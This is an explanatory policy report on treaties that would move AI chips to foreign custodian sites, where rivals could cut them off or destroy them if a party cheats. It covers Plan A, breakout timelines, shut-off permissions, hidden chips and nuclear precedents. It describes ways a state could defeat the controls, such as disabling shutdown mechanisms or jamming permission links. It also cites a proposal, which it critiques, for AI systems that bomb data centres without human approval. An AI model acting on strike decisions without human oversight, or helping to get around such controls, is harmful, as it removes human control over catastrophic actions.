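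## How would a treaty use relocated chips to deter defection?

A treaty could deter cheating by having each party move most of its AI chips to agreed sites abroad and use them over the network. If a party broke the treaty, the country guarding its chips or a rival government would switch them off, confiscate them or destroy them. This threat would deter a party only if it had too few chips at home to finish the forbidden work and could not replace the lost ones before the others responded.

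The most detailed proposal is Plan A, the US–Chinese agreement described in *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this scenario in July 2026 and presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

### From inventory to cut-off

The parties to the treaty would first declare their chips, check each other's declarations and agree how many each may keep at home. The rest would go to sites in a country that both sides accept. This country, the custodian, would guard the buildings, supply the power and admit inspectors. New chips would go straight from the factory to these sites.

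A relocated chip still works for its owner, who gives up custody but keeps the computing power until somebody cuts it off.

If inspectors found a forbidden training run, the other parties would have to agree that the violation was real and then choose a response:

| Action | Who could take it | Reversible? | How the owner might resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the network | Custodian | Yes | Continue the run with staff inside the building |
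| Cut the power | Custodian | Yes | Use backup generators |
| Refuse permission to run | Holder of the permission key | Yes | Tamper with the chips beforehand |
| Confiscate the chips | Custodian | Yes, if they stay intact | Lock or erase the software |
| Destroy the chips | Custodian or rival | No | Defend the site with troops or interceptors |

The idea grew out of a more aggressive proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would sabotage any rival that made a bid for AI dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asked what an acceptable form of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" might look like. Relocation is one answer, because the parties would agree in advance where the chips are and how others could reach them. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi calls the plan's threat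 to destroy chips a version of MAIM.

A treaty would be safer if the custodian could take reversible actions, such as cutting power to the chips, that could be tried before missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on ballistic attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

### How many chips could stay at home?

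How many chips each party could keep at home depends on what the treaty forbids. Suppose it forbids a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the size of Grok 4's, and the parties want a defector to need at least a year to complete one at home. At the speed assumed for the 190-day run in the earlier estimates, each party could keep about 18,000 GB300s, equal to some 45,000 H100s. The United States has around 14 million H100s' worth of chips on its soil, by the estimates used earlier, so it would have to move or shut down about 99.7 percent of them.

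Under a limit of 10^24 operations, each party could keep only about 36 GB300s. Even a rule that moved 80 percent of all chips abroad would therefore leave the United States with far more chips than it would need to break either limit.

### How fast would the cut-off have to be?

The parties would have to cut off the chips before the training run ended, and preferably long before. Suppose a defector uses all its chips for a 190-day run, has 80 percent of them abroad, and keeps a copy of the half-trained model at home. After a cut-off on day t, the remaining work takes five times as long, so the run ends on day

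t + 5 × (190 − t)

A cut-off on day 60 delays the end of the run to day 710, but a cut-off on day 180 delays it only to day 230. A cut-off after day 190 has no effect on this run, because the finished model may already be in the home country.

The defector can also rebuild. Finke cites build times of about four months at the fastest recorded speed and 12 months on the fastest plan for a gigawatt site. If the defector loses a share h of its chips and takes time b to replace them, the delay is at most h × b, because it lacks that share for no longer than b.

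| Cut-off | Run ends, no rebuilding | Run ends, rebuilt in 12 months | Run ends, rebuilt in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 910 | Day 482 | Day 286 |
| Day 60 | Day 710 | Day 482 | Day 286 |
| Day 120 | Day 470 | Day 470 | Day 286 |
| Day 180 | Day 230 | Day 230 | Day 230 |

If the defector can rebuild in four months, even a cut-off on day 10 delays it by only about three months. In that case, faster inspections would not help as much as measures that slow rebuilding.

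Both build times hold only if the defector can get new chips. If the other parties controlled the factories, rebuilding could take years. If the defector controlled them, Forethought argues, the others would have to destroy the factories as well as the data centres. A party could also prepare to rebuild in less than four months, for example by putting up buildings with power and cooling but no chips, which might look harmless to an inspector who only counted chips. A treaty would therefore also have to limit large empty data centres and stocks of unused chips.

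A cut-off slows research less than it slows a single training run. Researchers can choose smaller experiments, and more computing power brings them diminishing returns. Forethought reports an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the computing power would make AI-driven research about five times as fast. In Gan's model, four times the computing power makes research only twice as fast. Applied in reverse, these assumptions give:

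| Share of chips lost | Length of a fixed training run | Length of research, AI Futures Project estimate | Length of research, Gan's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 5 times as long | 3.1 times | 2.2 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | 5 times | 3.2 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 25 times | 10 times |

A defector that loses its chips still has its knowledge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that a country that already has AI systems that can automate AI research may have a very short breakout time, even with little computing power. The parties might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, and verifying the deletion looks difficult. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that deterrence could plausibly slow AI progress for a while but not stop it for good.

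### What happens when a party leaves lawfully?

Most treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice, so a relocation treaty would have to specify who keeps the chips when a party leaves. If the chips were returned during the notice period, a party could escape the penalty by giving notice before it cheated. If they stayed abroad or the custodian disabled them, governments would be more reluctant to sign.

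Finke recommends requiring four months' notice to withdraw from an agreement that limits training computation. That would be at the 28th percentile for length among the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. Finke wants the period to be short so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre.

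If a relocation treaty required only four months' notice of withdrawal, a party could announce its withdrawal, build a new data centre at the fastest recorded speed, and have it ready on the day its duties ended. The notice period should be longer than the rebuild time, or the ban on building at home should continue until the other members have had time to respond. The drawback, as Finke's example shows, is that members would be slower to react to an outsider.

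### Shut-off switches and renewable permissions

Parties could also disable chips electronically, either by sending a command to a shut-off switch or by withholding a renewable permission, an encrypted message that the chip must receive regularly to keep running.

A defector can keep chips running by jamming the link to a shut-off switch, but if the chips depend on renewed permissions, jamming the link that carries them makes the chips stop when the last permission expires. A broken cable would also halt lawful work this way, which is a reason to make each permission last longer. If permissions last seven days and the rival stops renewing them on day 60, the last chips stop by day 67.

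Finke describes proposals in which treaty members collectively hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them could halt development by withholding its key. Such a system could work without relocating the chips, but an owner with the chips in its own building would have years to look for a way around the lock. Forethought warns that a defector might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism before cheating. Keeping the chips abroad makes tampering harder and lets the custodian cut their power if the electronic lock fails. Finke assumes a more pessimistic case in which no such keys exist and the main reason to comply is reputation.

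### The draft agreement

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would find existing chips, track new ones and gather them in monitored facilities. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place outside these facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant features built into the chips could reduce the need for visits and allow more kinds of safe use.

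Intelligence agencies and police would search for undeclared chips using supply records, power consumption data, whistleblower reports and challenge inspections. Countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke its rules could face sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

Relocation would require parties to gather their chips in monitored facilities anyway. If those facilities were in a party's own country, inspectors could report a violation, but the coalition would have to act against chips on the violator's soil, using electronic locks if it had them and force if it did not. The custodian could act first if the facilities were abroad. The cap of 16 H100s would also meet the condition on home chips, if parties couldn't link many small groups of chips into one large system.

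Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Relocating only those two countries' chips would therefore not be enough for long.

### Where would Plan A put the chips?

Plan A would gather nearly all chips in "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The post's author wrote some of the Plan A scenario. A whitesite is defined by its licence and inspections, so it need not be abroad.

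Forethought describes a plan that uses foreign sites as a further safeguard. American data centres would be in Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, next to the United States. American chips would need "continue" messages from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. If either government detected a violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres. Forethought calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

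Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's creators, described the foreign sites in an interview as one option. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises his proposal as destroying any computing power added after the deal, through switches that the rival controls, sites in third countries, or both. The third-country sites are meant to let a government destroy data centres "bloodlessly" without starting a world war.

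Under Plan A, each country would keep its pre-deal computing power in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach, so a defector would still have chips. Destroying the relocated chips would return everyone to roughly the position they held before the deal. Plan A therefore fails the condition on home chips if the aim is to stop a forbidden run altogether, but it is meant to keep a collapse of the deal from setting off a much faster race than the one the deal had prevented.

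That danger would grow every year. According to Forethought, the world's computing power in the scenario rises about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, might take a year with the chips of 2030. At the scenario's rates, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The other side would have to detect the violation and remove the chips within that time. A seven-day permission would use up half of the two weeks available in 2033 and would be useless by 2040.

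The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 percent of existing chips if both governments enforced the deal well. Astral Codex Ten explains that most chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and that investigators could trace most of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop. 80,000 Hours estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that each new data centre would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent more.

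Readiness is a bigger problem than cost. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet. Core work on physical inspection and reliable reporting had not started or was behind schedule. AI 2040 gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

### How long would the agreement hold?

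In Gan's model, the more chips countries add during a pause, the less time they have to respond to cheating, and the more monitoring they need to deter it. To find when the pause would stop being worthwhile, Gan compares the cost of that monitoring with what each country gains from cooperating.

In the main example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months, when the time available to respond falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make cooperation fail from the start. Verified safety research by both countries would extend cooperation from 18.9 months to 25.5. All of these periods are well short of the five-year pause in Plan A.

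The dates depend on assumed values for each country's gains and for how quickly the lagging country learns from the leader, so 18.9 months is not a forecast.

Gan does not model relocation, but the model suggests that relocation's effect would depend on how quickly the other side could remove the chips. If the chips added during the pause were abroad and the other side could remove them at once, a cheating country would have only its older chips at home, and the time to respond would shrink more slowly or not at all. If removal took several months, the cheating country would have the new chips for most of its run, and relocation would change little.

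### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Forethought's most serious objection is that the injured party would have good reasons not to act. If the United States cheated under Plan A, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that the United States would then destroy Chinese ones. Fear of retaliation, which deters governments from using nuclear weapons, would also deter China from punishing the violation.

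China might weaken its own position by punishing the United States. In the scenario's figures for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China 20 percent. In cold storage, the United States has 80 percent and China 8 percent. If both sides carried out the threat, China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth. The parties could avoid this by storing equal amounts, but the United States would have to give up its lead in advance.

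Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would make the threat credible, but a false alarm would then cause an economic disaster. A better first step would be to suspend the chips' permissions automatically for a few days when suspicious evidence appears, while inspectors investigate. Some work would be lost if the alarm were false, but the government that raised it would not have to decide at once whether to destroy much of both economies.

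Forethought instead favours limiting new chips and chip factories at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if this proved riskier, but they would find it much harder to destroy chips their economies had come to rely on. But secret projects can copy software more easily than they can obtain chips. The AI Futures Project prefers more chips, partly because larger models may reason in a form humans can follow.

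### Could the custodian become a compute power?

A custodian with millions of chips might decide to use them. If the United States divided the chips on its soil, equivalent to 14 million H100s, equally among ten countries, each would hold the equivalent of 1.4 million, more than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A determined government might get them working within months, based on the earlier estimate for a seized data centre.

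Choosing custodians with little AI expertise would reduce the danger. But a weak custodian might be unable to protect the chips from a powerful neighbour, and a rival close enough to destroy a data centre is often close enough to capture it. In Forethought's account of Plan A, if China seized American chips in Mongolia, it would have both the machines and the authority to send their "continue" messages.

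The best safeguard against seizure is to require permission from both the owner and the rival for the chips to run. The chips would stop if either withheld permission, so neither China nor Mongolia could use captured chips without American consent. A thief might still break the locks eventually, so the parties would also need a way to disable the chips permanently.

A third major AI power would complicate the choice of sites. Forethought imagines Europe catching up and putting some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer stop a European violation without China's help, and China might prefer to join the Europeans.

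### Would a treaty encourage a first strike?

A party would gain much if it could destroy its rival's chips and save its own. If two sides with equal computing power each had 80 percent of their chips abroad and both lost them, they would remain equal. If only one side lost them, the other would have five times as much computing power. Forethought suggests that a defector might disrupt its rival's military and fly in troops to protect its own data centres abroad. It proposes banning each country's forces from the area around that country's own data centres.

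The threat could also serve purposes unrelated to AI safety. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that China might want to destroy everyone's chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did. This argument has some support, since Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. China might in turn fear that an unstable American president would use the threat recklessly.

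Evidence of cheating would also be ambiguous. Radar can detect a missile launch, but *Is it Actually a Deal?* predicts that AI experts would disagree about whether a violation had occurred. The essay also objects that Plan A has no formal procedure for settling disputes before a government resorts to destroying chips. A co-author of the plan replied that he would welcome a better procedure, and that research transparency and the threat to chips would still be better than the present situation.

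That reply does not address the worry about a first strike, because a government can misuse the threat even if the rest of the treaty works well. A court or panel that had to rule within a few days would help, as long as the chips stayed suspended while it deliberated.

### Espionage

Foreign custody and inspections would give spies more opportunities to steal models and trade secrets. Friedman notes that each side would have to trust the other not to use inspections to gather intelligence.

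Plan A addresses the risk of theft by leaving less to steal. Companies would publish how they train their models, while their conversations with customers would stay private. Data centres would also have such slow outside connections that copying a model over the network would take decades, according to Astral Codex Ten. The slow connections would also strengthen the penalty for defecting, because a defector could not keep a copy of its half-trained model at home and would have to start again after a cut-off.

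But a connection that slow would make a foreign data centre hard to use. At about 13,000 bits a second, copying a one-terabyte model would take 20 years, but the connection would be far too slow to serve many customers. Much larger models would permit faster connections. Inspectors could also allow more traffic if they checked its content, but that would weaken customers' privacy, which already worries critics. *Is it Actually a Deal?* says that the plan would let governments tap most AI traffic in readable form, and that only a small share of chips would come with a guarantee that no one stored the data. The plan's author replied that it would still work if customers' use were much more private.

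### Hidden chips

Relocation has no effect on chips that inspectors never find. If each country hid 1.5 percent of its computing power today, the United States would have hidden chips equivalent to about 216,000 H100s, and China about 30,000. If the hidden chips could work together, the American ones could complete the 190-day run in about 77 days and the Chinese ones in about 18 months. Either group could exceed a limit of 10^24 operations within days.

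China may be able to hide more than 1.5 percent. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is equivalent to 290,000 H100s, almost ten times as many as in this example. Some of those chips are probably in large data centres that inspectors would find. Trade records can help inspectors search, but slowly. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it does not show where the chips are now.

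The AI Futures Project thinks hidden chips would probably not win a race. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of a country's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A reader's comment on the group's blog quotes it as saying that such a project has less than a 10 percent chance of winning in the scenario. The reader objects that China could still benefit from joining the deal and cheating, because the deal would slow the United States anyway.

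The estimate is more reassuring for Plan A than for a treaty with a fixed limit, because under Plan A lawful projects would keep growing and a secret one would fall further behind. A secret project could overtake everyone who obeyed a fixed limit, and removing the relocated chips would not stop it.

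## Are today's arrangements a precedent for treaty-based relocation?

The Gulf deals are a useful precedent for the practical side of relocation. They show that companies can run chips thousands of kilometres from home and that foreign operators will accept American conditions to get them. They are a poor precedent for the political side, because no state has yet moved its chips abroad so that a rival could take them away.

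### The Gulf deals and a relocation treaty

| Feature | Gulf arrangements | Treaty-based relocation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Trade, alliance and keeping chips away from China | Making it slow and costly for a party to break limits on AI |
| Who is reassured | The United States, about the host and its customers | Each party, about its rivals |
| Who may inspect | US officials, and Nvidia under its own plans; most terms are unpublished | Inspectors from rival states or an international body |
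| Are duties mutual? | No, the limits on chips bind only the host's side | Yes, every party gives up custody of most of its chips |
| Who can remove the chips | The host, by force; the United States can stop only future supplies | The custodian, or a rival with the right to disable or destroy them |
| What happens on exit | BIS can revoke licences without notice, but delivered chips stay where they are | The treaty sets a notice period and decides who keeps the chips |

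The Gulf deals are mutual in one respect, because the Emirates promised to build or finance equally large data centres in the United States. If the Emirati government seized Microsoft's chips, Washington could freeze Emirati property in Texas. That resembles treaty-based relocation, because each side has valuable assets within the other's reach. However, the Emirates would lose mainly money, and the seized chips would keep running.

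The exit terms are also less settled than those of a treaty. The United States eased its export controls on the UAE through a regulation that BIS could issue without inviting public comment, according to the Federal Register notice. BIS could use the same process to tighten or loosen them again, and China would have no say.

### Could China rely on the Gulf arrangements?

Even if today's security conditions worked perfectly, China would not know whether OpenAI was training a model in Abu Dhabi that a treaty forbade. The conditions are meant to let American auditors find every chip, stop Chinese companies from renting any, and keep the Emirati army out of the buildings. No published condition limits what American companies may train, and any reports go to Washington.

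For China, the Gulf sites mostly add to American computing power. China would gain little even if it learned of a violation and persuaded the Emirates to cut off the sites' electricity. By the earlier estimate, losing a full year of planned chip deliveries to the Emirates would lengthen a 190-day American training run by 13 days.

Harack and colleagues classify these two kinds of deal separately. When one state transfers resources to another, the sender wants evidence that the recipient won't use them against it. When states agree to regulate AI, each has to show the others that its computing follows the rules. Success with the first kind of deal is therefore weak evidence that governments could manage the second.

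Their design for verifying compliance with AI rules uses foreign territory but would not require a country to send most of its chips abroad. The country would keep a data centre at home, where equipment would record cryptographic commitments, digital fingerprints that lock in a record of what the chips computed without revealing it. A second data centre on neutral territory, using hardware that both sides had checked, would compare the fingerprints with the original data. This second centre would keep the data secret but report whether the country had followed the rules.

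A Gulf state could host such a centre, and its experience with American chips would be relevant. But the neutral centre could only expose a violation, and the violator would still have its chips.

A relocation treaty would require American companies to send most of their advanced chips abroad, whereas American policy has previously encouraged keeping them at home. The AI Diffusion Rule capped chip exports to most countries. An American company that wanted to exceed the caps had to commit to keeping most of its advanced chips in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

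### The Emirates' promise not to enrich uranium

The Emirates have accepted foreign limits on a sensitive technology before. In 2009 they signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which allowed American companies to export reactors, components and fuel. In return, the Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on their territory, both of which can produce material for nuclear weapons.

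The agreement runs for 30 years, and its text is public. The Emirates also had to give inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, wider access before the United States would license exports. If the Emirates break the main terms, the United States may stop cooperating and demand the return of what it supplied. The Emirates now have four working reactors, built by a South Korean-led group, and no enrichment plant.

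Several parts of this bargain could carry over to chips. A host could promise in a public agreement not to train models above a set size, let an international body check that it complies, and accept that the supplier could demand the chips back. The July 2026 chip rule is much weaker. It placed no new duty on the Emirati government, and no published term gives the United States a right to recover delivered chips.

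The nuclear agreement also has an equal-treatment clause. If the United States gives another Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons better terms, the Emirates may ask to renegotiate. Chip hosts would probably want the same protection, since Saudi Arabia and the Emirates compete for the same investment. A concession to one host could then spread to the others.

The promise not to enrich uranium is harder to copy for AI. A country can run a power reactor without owning an enrichment plant, so inspectors can treat any such plant as a violation. AI has no equally clear dividing line, because the same chips can run a chatbot and train a forbidden model on the same day. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips exist and also check how they are being used.

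Fuel also gives a nuclear supplier more leverage than a chip supplier has. Reactors of this type need fresh fuel about every 18 months, so a cut-off eventually stops them unless the owner has a stockpile or another supplier. A host cut off from replacement chips would still have between 54 and 97 percent of its chips working after a year, based on the failure rates used earlier.

The biggest difference is that the 2009 agreement places its duties only on the United Arab Emirates. The United States did not give up enrichment, and Emirati inspectors did not gain access to American plants. The agreement is a good model for a stricter Gulf chip deal, but it is of little help in working out how the United States could reassure China.

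### Iran's shipment of uranium to Russia

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is closer to relocation because it moved nuclear material abroad to lengthen Iran's breakout time. This was the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not including the time to build the bomb.

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The deal limited Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, measured as uranium hexafluoride, for 15 years. Iran could sell its excess uranium abroad in exchange for natural uranium. For 10 years, it could also enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges, down from about 19,000 installed.

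In December 2015 a ship carried more than 11 tonnes of Iran's low-enriched uranium to Russia. John Kerry, then the US secretary of state, said the shipment alone more than tripled Iran's breakout time, which had been two to three months. The nuclear deal's other limits were meant to extend it to at least a year.

Sending Iran's enriched uranium abroad helped a great deal, but Iran could have enriched more if it had kept all its centrifuges running. A treaty that relocated chips but left a party free to buy or make new ones would have the same weakness.

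Iran had to complete the main nuclear steps, and the IAEA had to confirm them, before most of the promised sanctions relief took effect in January 2016. An AI treaty could similarly delay access to new chips until inspectors confirm that the old ones have moved.

Relocating chips would be harder than moving the uranium in at least two ways. First, Iran sold its uranium and got natural uranium in return, so Russia had no duty to keep it available for Iranian use, whereas a country that relocates its chips would want to use them every day. Second, Russia already had plenty of enriched uranium and gained little military power from Iran's, but a Gulf state that received a million chips might gain a great deal by keeping them.

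Estimates of nuclear breakout time were also firmer. Physicists can calculate how long a given number of centrifuges needs to enrich a given stock of uranium, but better algorithms could make a promised one-year AI breakout time much shorter even if no chips were moved.

The deal's collapse shows that relocation delays a weapons program only while limits on rebuilding the stockpile hold, and that those limits can fail after a party withdraws. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019. The uranium already in Russia stayed there, but Iran made more. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days.

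Even without a withdrawal, several of the limits would have expired on fixed dates. Finke warns that AI developers who don't expect an agreement to be renewed could spend its last months preparing to expand. A relocation treaty with a known end date would give a party the same reason to prepare buildings and power for the chips it expected to get back.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's fuel bank comes closest to a neutral custodian. It stores low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan is responsible for guarding it and keeping it safe. The bank can hold 90 tonnes, enough for the core of a large power reactor.

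The IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank exists to supply countries that have lost their normal source of fuel for political reasons. A country can buy from it only if it has an IAEA safeguards agreement in force and meets other published conditions. The bank is meant to give governments less reason to build their own enrichment plants. Donors pledged about $150 million, including nearly $50 million from the United States and $10 million from the United Arab Emirates.

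A chip treaty could separate ownership from custody, as the IAEA does with its uranium bank in Kazakhstan. If an international body owned the chips in Abu Dhabi, neither the Emirati government nor Microsoft would have a legal claim to them. The IAEA also signed transit agreements with Russia and China because Kazakhstan is landlocked. A chip custodian would need similar agreements with its neighbours for replacement parts, network cables and inspectors.

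But the uranium bank in Kazakhstan did not require any government to give up custody of fuel it was using, so closing the bank would punish nobody. Stored uranium also needs little maintenance, whereas chips need power, cooling and repairs, and lose much of their value within a few years.

The experiment was small. At the $45,000 per chip assumed earlier, the bank's $150 million budget would buy about 3,300 GB300s, or roughly 0.04 percent of the world's AI computing power. That is far too little to deter a major power from cheating, though it might be enough to try out the neutral checking centre that Harack and colleagues propose.

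The IAEA's uranium bank in Kazakhstan took nearly nine years to set up. The agency's board approved it in December 2010, Kazakhstan signed the host agreement in August 2015, and the first uranium arrived in October 2019. In Gan's main example, a pause in AI development stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, so negotiators would need to settle most custody arrangements before a pause began.

A better use of the model might be an international fleet of chips that countries could rent as long as they obeyed the treaty. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common goal. A country that cheated would lose access to the fleet but keep its own chips, so the treaty would still need other ways to limit those chips.

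### What the present arrangements contribute

Those who see today's arrangements as a precedent can point to inspection practices. BIS has an export control officer in the Emirates, its 2024 programme for trusted data centres allowed on-site reviews, and Nvidia plans its own visits. Negotiators could draft a treaty faster by starting from existing ways of counting chips and checking customers. The case for a precedent would be stronger if the inspectors had published how often they visited and what they found.

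Chip records are a more solid contribution to treaty-based relocation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry in which owners or operators would tell a central regulator which chips they have and where. Parts of such a registry now exist. American companies that receive chips without a licence in Malaysia and four other countries must report monthly, and Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports, according to The Vanguard USA. Nvidia's software collects location data from some operators.

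If companies reported receiving 10,000 chips in Malaysia and the country's import records showed only 8,000, inspectors would know where to start looking. But these records cover third countries, and a US–Chinese agreement would need records of the chips in the United States and China. Neither government has offered the other a register of the chips in its own territory.

Hosts are also getting used to foreign conditions that still apply after the chips are delivered. Under the November 2026 rule, suppliers must warn recipients that a later change of use could require a licence, as National Law Review notes. If a data centre refuses to share information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

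These conditions work because operators want more American chips. A treaty could create a similar incentive by having members sell chips only to operators that admitted its inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a related option, in which an international authority would license exports to an agreed list of countries. The paper warns that such controls would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break them. If the United States left the treaty, for example, it could again decide alone where to send American chips.

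The Gulf sites also show that an owner can be far from its chips. Microsoft already serves cloud customers from the Emirates. Companies could therefore use relocated chips the way they already use remote ones, but relocation would require far more foreign sites. By the best estimate in the earlier section, only around 12 percent of American-controlled chips are abroad, compared with 80 percent or more in the relocation examples.

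### Why they fall short

The first difficulty is that Washington has treated its security conditions as something to trade, and eased them for G42 after the Emirates fought beside the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was not enforced, would have been stricter and blocked even approved companies from building the largest data centres in many countries.

Relaxing conditions for a trusted ally may be reasonable in trade policy, but in a treaty it would make the host useless as a custodian, because the other side would expect the host to favour its ally. China would have little reason to believe that the Emirates would disable American chips at Beijing's request while depending on American weapons for defence against Iran.

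The Gulf might be a more plausible place for Chinese chips than for American ones. The United States could reach them easily there, and the Emirates and Saudi Arabia still do business with China. But China would probably prefer another custodian, because its chips would be near American forces, within range of Iranian drones, and in countries that might hand them to the United States.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because a rival would not accept limits on its own AI programme in return for safeguards whose terms it could not read. When the Gulf deals were announced, Just Security noted that it was unclear how much say Washington would keep over the chips' use and who could use the data centres remotely. The July rule answered some questions about who may receive chips, but most of the security conditions remain unpublished.

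A relocation treaty would require the host to let Chinese experts examine the buildings and perhaps the machines. That would mean changing the present conditions, which aim to keep Chinese companies and equipment away from American chips.

That would worry American companies for good reason. Harack and colleagues say that no civilian AI data centre is currently believed to be secure against serious attacks by a capable state. They also recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. The Abu Dhabi cluster would be an awkward first site because it is near an air base that hosts American troops.

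International inspectors might be easier to accept, but the IAEA has no equivalent for AI. Even if governments created one, its inspectors would need equipment that could check a training run without exposing the tenant's model.

Finally, the Gulf states want computing power for themselves. G42 and Humain both hope to train advanced models, whereas an ideal custodian would have no plans to use the chips it guards. A treaty could compensate the custodian partly with supervised access to the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes to encourage them to join. Supervised access would give the custodian less reason to seize the chips, but it might not satisfy a government that wanted its own frontier model.

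The case against treating today's arrangements as a precedent is stronger. Hosting has shown that the engineering can work and has produced some useful records, but a US–Chinese treaty depends on each government giving the other a credible hold over its chips, which the Gulf deals do not attempt. A better precedent would be a small site in a neutral country where the United States and China each placed a few thousand chips, both sent inspectors, and either could switch off the other's machines. It would have a negligible effect on breakout, but it would test whether the two governments could accept such an arrangement.

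### Has the US–China dialogue discussed where chips should stand?

There is no public report that anyone in the US–China AI dialogue, or any official in either government, has proposed placing chips in foreign countries as a safeguard. This evidence comes mainly from press coverage, so there could have been a private proposal.

The US and China announced the dialogue after President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The US government calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI. In the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but they do not mention chips.

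In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent announced an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards for AI but had not defined them.

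In his remarks about the meeting, Bessent discussed chips as a matter of American export policy and did not present their location as something the two countries might negotiate. He said that the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence and that the new rule had curtailed remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

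Earlier talks suggest why Beijing might resist. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally saw American proposals for limits as a trap.

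A request to move Chinese chips abroad would probably deepen that suspicion. China has far fewer chips than the United States and has struggled to obtain more. If both countries moved 80 percent of their chips abroad, the United States would still have about seven times as much computing power at home as China, by Epoch AI's estimates. China might insist on equal stocks at home, which would require the United States to move a much larger share of its chips than China.

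The United States and China can still reach narrower agreements. In November 2024 they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. But Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the Megaspeed listing, said the September summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could currently support, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

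The incident channel could eventually help with hosted chips. If drones hit a data centre in Abu Dhabi, its owner's government could use the channel to tell the other side which chips had stopped responding, before anyone mistook the outage for a violation. Both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report incidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that they would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to report to each other.
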